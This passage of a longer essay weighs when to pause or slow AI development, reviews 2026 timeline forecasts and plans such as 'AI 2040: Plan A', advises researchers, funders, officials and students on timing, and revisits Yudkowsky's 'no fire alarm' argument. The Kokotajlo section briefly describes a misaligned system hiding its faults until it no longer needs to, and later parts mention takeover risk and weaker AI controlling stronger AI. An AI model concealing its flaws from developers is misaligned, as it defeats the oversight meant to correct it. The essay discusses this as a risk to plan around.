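The two views can also lead people who agree on the facts to different conclusions. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that humanity could easily be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. In Bostrom's model, the old and the sick should usually want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

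In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Another reader said that the paper's calculation assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem, and expected people to quote it anyway as support for going faster. Bostrom apparently replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it might be part of a better view. The 97% limit deserves particular caution. By the same arithmetic, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy, but few would call that acceptable.

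### Why a late pause may never come

Even if a month of pause is worth far more late than early, an early pause can be the better choice because a late one may not happen. If an early pause is certain, and a late one has a chance *q* of happening and is worth *v* times as much per month, the early pause is better whenever *q* is below 1/*v*. That threshold is 50% if a late month is worth twice as much as an early one, and 10% if it is worth ten times as much.

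Bostrom's Phase 2 starts when AGI first becomes ready to launch. People may miss that moment, especially if a company keeps its best system to itself. Bostrom also acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a series of advances and releases.

Developers may also refuse to stop, as Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause suggests. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to slow down, because this needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A government could order a longer pause, though it might exempt military projects or never lift the order. An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to continue, but it would need strict enforcement, which could become dangerous or make the ban permanent. Bostrom sees more hope in a limited deal in which the United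 States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

The pause may also be too short. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts appeared earlier, thinks it's absurd to expect to solve alignment in three months, even with help from expert-level AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he explains that a clever misaligned system may hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so developers can't just find each fault and fix it. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. He doubts that people working without AI could solve alignment in a decade.

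Early pauses have problems too, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways pausing could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. If campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, people may take their later warnings less seriously. This conflicts with the claim that slowing AI now makes it easier to slow later. Either could be true, depending on what the first attempt leaves behind. The next government can build on a law with inspectors and working definitions, but it inherits little from a halt that simply expires, apart from the memory of its drawbacks.

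### Plan A: a slowdown of more than a decade

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer slowdown. The United States and China make a deal under which superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he imagines an American president deciding on the deal in 2028 or 2029. The slowdown would last more than a decade, but it would start at about the time others call crunch time.

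The plan has four principles. Countries ban intelligence explosions, so that AI improves at closer to its historical pace. Developers publish nearly everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Other companies and countries get time to catch up with the leaders. If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the computing power built since it began.

In the scenario, AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when it would be better than top human experts, and then stop there while large numbers of these systems worked on alignment. Cotton-Barratt's curve suggests a delay at about this point, just before the stage he considers most dangerous. Life would still change very fast, with the economy roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans having jobs by 2036 or 2037. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

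The plan deliberately gives up the leads that a developer might want to spend on a pause of its own. That makes sense if the agreement holds, because no developer then needs a lead to stop. If it fails, several developers could be level and ready to race, with far more computing power than when the deal began. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Kokotajlo's estimate that they might have 10 or even 100 times as much, which would make the race even faster. The fourth principle is meant to prevent this. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, both could build in third countries, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

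Kokotajlo compares the deal to agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, because the country in the lead would be restraining itself. But he thinks their alliance during the Second World War is a closer parallel, because officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact and adjusted their plans. He also thinks countries have more reason to show restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons, since a country's own AI systems might turn on it.

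The team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. A 5 to 20% chance of a ten-year delay amounts to an expected delay of six months to two years. A certain one-year delay would therefore be a serious alternative to Plan A, if anyone could guarantee it and if it came late enough to be useful.

Much of the time the plan takes comes before the deal. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare and inspect, and the team expects verification equipment to add only 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one. But engineers still have to design the devices and show that they work. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress and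 would slow too. He suggests, for example, making companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Unlike the ban on large training runs, this would limit each company in proportion to its size, so it could slow research now without automatically letting smaller companies catch up.

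## How does the best timing depend on the arrival date and on a person's role?

Kokotajlo's team wrote Plan A for an American president who would agree to a slowdown in 2028 or 2029. By November 2026 the team thought AI research would probably be automated before then. Other forecasters still expect that to take a decade or more. Work that suits one of these timelines may achieve little on another, and how much that matters to someone depends on what they can do and how soon they can start.

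### What forecasters expected in late 2026

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates that date from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version of the model, the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date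 in spring 2028. But nobody knows the current uplift well, and starting from Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Halstead gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He lowered the model's own figures because they seemed too confident.

Three months later the team changed its forecasts sharply, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on 11 weeks of work with the company's data and staff. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

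In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They had given this less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive of their August forecasts. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point where a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier medians of 2028 and 2030 are therefore out of date.

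Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The February date comes from using only the runs of their model that match the figure of 1.7. It moves later if the runs must also match the slower pace they estimate for May. All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Outsiders can't check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse at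 real work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

METR and Naam could both be right, since METR's estimate of the doubled pace comes from well-specified tasks. If real research is much harder to automate than those tasks, scores could keep rising quickly for some time before anyone built a superhuman researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the opposite possibility, in which the acceleration compounds and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

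Some forecasts made before METR's report give much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and people with unusually good forecasting records. The website Metaculus collects predictions from the public about several milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
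| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", a stricter standard | October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |

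Some of the spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. An AI could take over research at one company years before any AI could outperform most lawyers, teachers and managers. But a gap of more than 20 years between the two would mean that automated research had produced little of the rapid progress that Kokotajlo's team expects from it. People with the earliest and latest forecasts therefore disagree about both when research will be automated and how much that will speed up progress.

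### The usual case for planning around an early date

Even people who doubt that transformative AI will arrive in 2027 sometimes plan as if it will. They argue that a person can achieve more in the early scenario because it is more neglected and more dangerous. It is neglected because there will be hardly any safety workers beyond those already in the field. Cotton-Barratt's model gives work aimed at early scenarios more weight for that reason.

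An early intelligence explosion is dangerous mainly because of its speed. Forethought expects it to run mostly on software improvements, the fastest of the three feedback loops it describes. Defences that rely on weaker AI systems to control stronger ones, as Cotra's plan does, work less well when the stronger systems improve too fast for the weaker ones to keep up. Safety work can also reduce the risk of takeover by more if that risk is 40% instead of 10%.

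Another advantage of an early date is that safety researchers have access to the leading AI companies. Many now work at these companies or collaborate with them, so the companies are fairly likely to use their ideas. By 2035 other companies may have taken the lead, or a government may be running the main project and excluding outsiders.

A high risk may still be hard to reduce. Researchers with one year left may well be able to remove a twentieth of a 40% risk but not a quarter of it. That would lower the risk by two percentage points, less than the 2.5 points from removing a quarter of a 10% risk. An early arrival would probably come from the current kind of AI, which may be easier to align than systems trained from scratch to win games, because today's systems learn from human writing first and absorb a lot about human values.

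### Three dates and two kinds of benefit

Forethought's January 2026 note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research.

If transformative AI arrived by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely be ahead. Governments and most industries would still make limited use of AI, and there would be no binding international agreements on transformative AI. The safety community would have plenty of money from its investments in AI companies, but wouldn't have time to spend most of it well.

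By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, though China would have a substantial chance of leading instead. Society would have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. Progress after automation would probably be slower than in the 2027 scenario.

By the end of **2045**, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. The safety field would have had 20 more years to grow, and people might have a long period to use controlled, human-level AI labour. Crowding might leave few great opportunities for extra money.

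Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if automation is 2 to 10 years away. Within that range, direct work has the most leverage near the early end and funding near the late end. For work that improves a future without takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on later dates, such as 2045, because it thinks humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if automation arrives later.

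This second recommendation is less secure than the first. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one. The same improvement to the future is then worth 1.5 times as much in the 2045 scenario. But a person could easily have half as much influence in that scenario, which would more than cancel the advantage. Forethought says it doesn't know whether such improvements will become easier or harder to make.

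Preventing coups, for example, may matter more if the early date is right. Mia, one of the note's two authors, estimates that an American project would gain a decisive advantage over all rivals with a probability of 85% in the 2027 scenario and 55% in the 2035 one. Given that advantage, the risk of a coup would be about 22% in 2027 and 10% in 2035, which makes the overall risk 18.7% and 5.5%. Someone who could halve it would remove about 9 percentage points in 2027 and fewer than 3 in 2035. Halving the risk would still matter more in the early scenario if humanity were twice as likely to avoid takeover in 2035. It might be much harder to do in one year than in nine, but a later date doesn't necessarily give people working to prevent coups more leverage.

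### How much better is a 2035 future?

Reducing takeover risk by a percentage point is worth more if the future it protects is better. Mia and her co-author, Will, therefore each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI takeover doesn't happen. Each row below assumes that the dangers in the rows above it have been avoided.

| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
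|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a world run by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between groups | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
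| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

For Mia's 2027 scenario, the multiplication is

0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21

Forethought gives 0.14 for Mia's 2045 scenario, but the four factors multiply to 0.16, so the long wait looks somewhat worse in the note than it should. Only the ratios between the values matter, because Forethought leaves out a fifth factor that it assumes is equal at every date.

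Mia estimates that the future is 1.29 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one (0.27/0.21), and Will estimates that it is 1.54 times as valuable (0.068/0.044). Forethought's premium of 30 to 50% on the later date comes from these ratios, before accounting for how likely each date is.

Forethought says the value is lower in 2027 mainly because the risk of extreme concentration of power is greater. But in the table, the row for that risk raises the value of 2035 by only 5% for Mia and 8% for Will. Most of the difference comes from the two rows about values and reflection. If those rows were the same in 2027 as in 2035, the advantage of the later date would shrink to about 4% for Mia and 6% for Will. Less extreme concentration of power affects the row about values, so Forethought's explanation may still be partly right, but the authors are mostly guessing in the rows about values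 and reflection.

China's role is easier to test, because Mia gives explicit weights for it. China gains a decisive advantage with a probability of 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in the 2035 one and 50% in the 2045 one, and a tiny group then takes control half the time. For 2035, the total risk of such control is

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.205

which gives the 80% in the table after rounding. Suppose that a Chinese lead were no more likely than an American one to put so few people in charge. The chance of avoiding that outcome would rise to 79% in 2027, 92% in 2035 and 94% in 2045. With the other rows unchanged, the 2035 future would then be 44% more valuable than the 2027 one, compared with about 30% before. If China instead already had a 50% chance of a decisive advantage in 2035, and the United States only 35%, the premium would fall to about 17%.

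Both changes leave 2035 ranked above 2027. The ranking of 2035 above 2045 is less robust, since worries about China also lower the later estimates for values and reflection. If a Chinese lead carried no extra risk and those two rows stayed at their 2035 levels, the 2045 future would be slightly more valuable than the 2035 one.

The authors warn that they could easily have ranked the early future highest if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They think the main lesson is to consider the value of the future at all when comparing dates.

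For most people, the probabilities they give each scenario will matter more than this premium. If someone gives 40% to the 2027 scenario and 20% to the 2035 one, preparing for 2027 is better as long as it removes at least 65 to 77% as much risk as preparing for 2035 would. If they gave the 2027 scenario only 5%, preparing for it would have to remove five or six times as much risk. So two people who both use Forethought's ratios can reach opposite conclusions if one accepts the November forecasts and the other accepts the expert survey.

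### Researchers who can start today

Forethought thinks that researchers who already know the field well should mostly plan for short timelines. In the 2027 scenario, skilled people would be scarce and newcomers would have no time to learn. Experienced researchers can start immediately, and their work over the next year is worth more in that scenario because so few others could replace them.

The most suitable work uses techniques that already exist. Forethought gives the example of detailed plans for reducing risk with such techniques. A researcher could also test which of a company's current safeguards would still work on a much stronger model. By contrast, a new theory of how AI systems form goals might take six years to become useful. It could be an excellent project for the 2035 scenario but would do almost nothing for the 2027 one.

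Long projects still make sense for some people in the field. Some of these projects must start early to be finished by 2035, and the researchers best placed to run them may have no special advantage at urgent work. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback. One researcher can rarely avoid both problems, but a research group can by putting most of its people on urgent work and keeping a few on slower questions.

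### Company staff and outside evaluators

Working inside a leading AI company is likely to be most useful if transformative AI arrives early. A safety researcher at today's front-runner can influence the decisive systems if they appear in 2027. By 2035 another company may have overtaken it, which would make the researcher's knowledge of its people and procedures much less useful. Staff therefore have a reason to use their influence soon, for instance by arguing for conditions on the next training run.

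They can also see what is happening before anyone else. Anthropic finished training three of the models that METR studied between July and October 2026, and had released none of them. According to The Indian Express, employees using its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Self-reports like these may be far too high, but outsiders didn't know about them until METR published its findings.

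KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had seen public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August, and thought the public version understated the acceleration overall. Employees who notice such a difference can press for a correction months before an outside investigator finds it.

Someone who wants this kind of information without joining an AI company could work for an outside evaluator. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access to its premises and researchers. This access still depends on company policy, and evaluators have to manage close ties with the people they assess. One co-author of METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. Evaluators should also act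 early, because they need time to settle such rules before a finding is urgent.

### Officials

Forethought puts policymakers who already understand AI in the same category as experienced researchers. A senior official who can change a procurement rule or call a meeting of ministers should generally give the early scenario more weight than their forecast alone would suggest, because few others could do the same job in time.

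The best timing is different for a junior official or someone who wants to run for office. Forethought notes that supporting candidates for state office or minor national posts helps mainly on longer timelines, because those candidates can later move up to more influential positions. The next elections to the United States Congress are in November 2028, and the winners take their seats in January 2029. Someone who starts a campaign now would reach Congress too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, but could have served for seven years by 2035.

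Officials may also gain influence if transformative AI arrives later. Forethought expects that, on longer timelines, government control of AI projects will become more likely and the safety community's access to company leaders will become less useful. Some people who understand AI should therefore enter government now, even if they can't affect events in 2027. Building a community of AI safety experts in China will also take time, and China's attitude to safety will matter more if AI comes later.

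### What funders should spend, and when

Forethought thinks that funders, unlike researchers, should give more weight to scenarios where transformative AI arrives around 2035. If it arrives in 2027, Forethought doubts that funders could find enough good projects to use tens of billions of dollars, since organisations can't recruit and train people fast enough. With more time, funders can build up projects gradually. They may also be able to pay for large amounts of controlled AI labour, which needs no recruitment.

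Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model in 2022 to work out how fast funders should spend. In it, a single funder divides money between research, which makes AI safer, and influence over how developers build it. Unspent money earns a return that starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The user sets around 40 inputs, including the likely arrival dates, the difficulty of making AI safe, and how quickly extra spending loses its value.

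The funder tries to maximise the chance that AI arrives safely:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, mostly accounts for other disasters that could make the work useless. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate, so the first efforts add little, later ones add much more, and the last ones add little again.

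Extra spending in any one year has sharply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as much new research. Someone who saved ten years' budget and spent it all in the final year would get about twice as much research as in one ordinary year, while spreading it evenly would produce ten times as much. This is a strong reason not to save everything for crunch time, even if research then is somewhat more valuable.

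The best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030 was roughly 25 to 35% of capital a year if the median arrival date for transformative AI was 2030, about 8 to 18% if it was 2040, and about 5 to 15% if it was 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5 to 15% better than spending only the returns on the capital.

Greater difficulty in making AI safe can raise or lower the best spending rate, depending on when AI arrives. If safety is hard and AI arrives late, the funder should save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. If AI arrives soon, the funder has no time to save and should spend quickly.

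One reviewer objected to treating all funders as a single funder. A real funder must consider that others may spend less when it spends more, which turns the problem into a game that is much harder to solve. Cook answered that funders of AI safety share a goal closely enough for the simplification to work. The objection is probably stronger now that governments and companies also pay for safety research.

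The reviewer also found an error in how the model handles a final period in which the funder knows the exact arrival date. The value of spending before and during that period depended on whether the user entered money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending in such a period, so the error doesn't affect them. It does cast doubt on two side results, in which a final period of six months raised the value of the best plan by 36% and a final period of a year raised it by 56%. The reviewer thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable in general.

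Another reader suspected that spending at the recommended rates would do harm, perhaps by giving the movement a reputation for waste. The model assumes an endless supply of projects whose quality declines gradually, but funders may run out of projects that do any good. It also assumes that spending can't delay AI, though delay is one of the main things a funder might want to pay for.

The starting capital has changed too. Cook and Corlouer counted $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Without his money, their method gives about $2.3 billion for AI safety instead of the $4 billion they used, and less starting capital lowers the best spending rate.

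None of the published scenarios has a median as early as 2027. A funder who was sure of that date and spent 35% of its capital in the last year would leave about two-thirds unused, and unspent money has no value in the model. But spending it all at once would again raise the problem Forethought describes, the difficulty of finding good projects. Such a funder could approve grants faster and fund things that need few new people, such as computing power for existing research teams. A funder who gives substantial weight to both 2027 and 2035 should spend much faster than 3% a year but keep enough for the later date.

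### Campaigners

A campaigner's best timing depends on whether the public and politicians will remember a warning that turns out to be too early. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right about 2027, a campaign that waits for stronger evidence will start too late.

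If the forecast of transformative AI in 2027 is wrong, the campaign may lose credibility. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so its failure after a successful slowdown wouldn't show that the warning was mistaken, but most people would still see that the predicted event hadn't happened. Campaigners can reduce this risk by saying that arrival in 2027 is possible and dangerous enough to justify action, without promising it.

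Some demands are useful no matter when transformative AI arrives. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as agreeing that the debate most urgently needs much more and better evidence, and Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. A rule requiring companies to disclose how much AI speeds up their research would help settle their disagreement about how close the danger is, and it would give a later campaign better evidence. A demand for an immediate halt has a larger benefit if transformative AI is a year away, but it offers less to build on if it's a decade away. Campaigners who are unsure of the date have reason to pursue disclosure even while they argue for a pause.

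### Students and people changing career

Students usually have the weakest reason to plan for 2027. Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable on that timeline than on the 2035 or 2045 ones, because most students couldn't contribute in time. This assessment is about outreach, but it also bears on whether a student should finish a degree or leave to work now.

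Suppose a student thinks AI research is equally likely to become fully automated at the end of 2027 or at the end of 2035, and that human work will stop mattering then. Starting now gives the student about one year of work in the first case and nine in the second. Three more years of training would double what the student achieves each year, but leave no years to work in the first case and six in the second.

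- Start now: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5
- Train first: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 × 2 = 6

Training is slightly better. If a year of work is worth three times as much in the early scenario, because so few people are available, the two plans are equal. If the student gives the early date only a 20% chance, a year of work there must be worth 12 times as much to justify leaving. A first-year student who could do only routine tasks is unlikely to reach even the threefold figure, while a doctoral student who already does useful safety research may well exceed it.

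The length and subject of the training matter as much as the date AI arrives. A three-month research placement takes up little of a career if AI comes late, and still leaves most of the year for work if it comes early. Students who choose a long course also have to consider whether AI will have taken over its subject before they graduate. Cotra's suggestion to specialise in what will be hardest for AI is useful here, though those subjects may change before the course ends.

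People changing career can have as little experience in AI safety as students and still need much less time to become useful. A security engineer who already protects large computer networks might be useful to an AI company within weeks, so they should plan more like an experienced researcher than a student. A teacher who wants to become a machine-learning researcher may need several years and should plan mostly for the later dates. If AI arrives early, the teacher would help more in a job that uses existing skills, such as training new safety staff, than by taking a second degree.

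## Could there be a fire alarm for advanced AI?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that no clear sign will appear shortly before transformative AI, and that people who wait for one will start too late. Such a sign would make it much easier to choose between early and late work. Until it appeared, students could finish their degrees and campaigners could avoid risking their credibility.

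### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky begins by noting that a fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. Smoke from under a door is much stronger evidence, yet people hesitate over smoke and walk out when the alarm rings. He attributes this to embarrassment. Someone who gets up because of a little smoke may look panicky, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks people mistake their fear of looking foolish for doubt about whether there is a fire.

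Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that researchers who said in 2017 that general AI was too far away for useful safety work were waiting for an alarm without saying what it would be. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, sensible people would start preparing at once, or at least schedule what to start when.

He gave several reasons to expect no alarm. Even the people about to make a breakthrough may not expect it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Anyone outside the leading project knows even less. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have now, but tools can improve quickly. In 2017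 one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

Yudkowsky also suspected that little reasoning lay behind the distant dates. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that general AI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples. In a survey of 352 researchers, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Researchers asked instead about every occupation gave 121 years. They had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later, but few of them can have had a firm date in mind.

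A forecast of when general AI will arrive can also stay the same until the day before it does. Suppose that general AI needs one more insight, which has a 5% chance of coming each year. The expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years, and it stays at 20 years for as long as nobody has had the insight. People who planned to act once the expected wait fell to five years would not act before general AI arrived. If it needed four insights that took five years each on average, the forecast would fall to 15, 10 and 5 years as they came, but only for people who knew that there were four. Yudkowsky thought nobody could know how many were left.

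He doubted that even a clear sign would help much. Institutions that ignore a danger for several bad reasons seldom drop all of them at the next warning. And if everyone agreed that AI was near and that a certain response was right, many people would already be working on that response, so those who had waited would add little.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's evidence about embarrassment comes from an experiment in Latane and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while white smoke came through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

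| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, a result very unlikely to be due to chance, even with such a small sample. In the other five, the students stayed even when the smoke made them cough.

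The result fits more than one explanation. Latane and Darley thought people saw the others were calm and concluded there was no danger. Yudkowsky thinks they were worried but didn't want to show it. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, also describes diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes somebody else will deal with the problem. For AI, the right remedy depends on the explanation. Better evidence might be enough for people who misread their neighbours' calm, but people who hide their worry need to know that others won't judge them. If everyone is leaving the job to someone else, naming the person responsible in advance would help most.

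Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations of the experiment and called the effect size "blatant", though he acknowledged that it might still fail to replicate, as many results in psychology have. A filmed rerun is a bigger problem for his argument, because a fire alarm also rings in it. Katja Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts, reports that the person who is alone jumps up to investigate, while people surrounded by actors stay in the room with the alarm ringing. A film of a few people can't show how common this is, but it suggests that an alarm doesn't always make leaving socially safe.

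### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that the fear of looking scared makes people less cautious around others. But she doubts that people are waiting for an alarm, or need one, because the kind of alarm Yudkowsky describes hardly exists for any danger, including fire. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm stayed where they were until somebody told them what to do. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, all ten people who died had been in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals before leaving. Grace isn't sure that embarrassment explains those deaths, or that the alarm rang in time to help.

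She also argues, against the theory, that hearing an alarm can't make it common knowledge that leaving is reasonable if people know that others sometimes ignore alarms. Even when everyone agrees that a danger is real, they may disagree about how much caution it calls for, with one person wanting to go and look while another is ready to jump out of the window.

Grace thinks alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep. They give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement, much as someone worried about AI can point to what the latest model does. In schools and dormitories, they mean that an authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. The noise is also unpleasant enough to drive out people who aren't frightened. People can promise beforehand to leave when the alarm rings, which looks less fearful than deciding on the spot. If-then commitments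 by AI companies work similarly. Most of these mechanisms can also work gradually, and for only a few people, without everyone changing their mind at once.

Groups without a fire alarm often work out whether there is a fire by talking. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Grace believes that concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering spread roughly like this, starting with a few worried scientists. So she doesn't think the lack of an alarm is a reason to rush into action. She would rather people weigh the evidence as it arrives and correct for their tendency to play it down.

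Grace's examples make a good case that groups can respond to a danger without an alarm, but they don't show that groups will respond quickly. It's good enough for concern to grow slowly if the danger grows slowly too. In Cotra's twelve-month window, people might still be asking whether there is a danger. Grace's most useful observation for that case is that people invented fire alarms. They decided how much smoke should set one off and taught everyone else what the sound means, and people could try to do the same for AI.

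### Tests that AI has already passed

People have already treated several achievements as possible alarms. Some once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. But the methods IBM's Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 were of little use for anything else, so people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening because the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated most, which makes each success weaker evidence than it seemed beforehand.

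Go was supposed to be a better test than chess, since a computer can't search through enough of the possible moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky took this more seriously than Deep Blue because AlphaGo's methods were more general, but he didn't think anyone could tell whether it meant general AI was ten years away.

One of the panellists he had questioned chose Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were getting 50 to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years. A few months later, a program scored about 70%. Language models passed 90% in 2019, and researchers moved on to harder tests.

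*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars to the proposed signs that AI has since achieved without convincing most people that general AI was close. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came closer to being an alarm. It made far more people aware of what AI could do, and attention to AI safety increased greatly afterwards. Before 2017, leading researchers had said they would believe general AI was near once an AI seemed clever in conversation, and ChatGPT arguably met that condition. But many people who were impressed by ChatGPT still didn't think general AI was near.

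Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been right that people would dispute every sign. He imagined critics in the last years before advanced AI objecting that AI couldn't write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. It now does both, and people argue instead about whether the papers are any good. Reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents wrote in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

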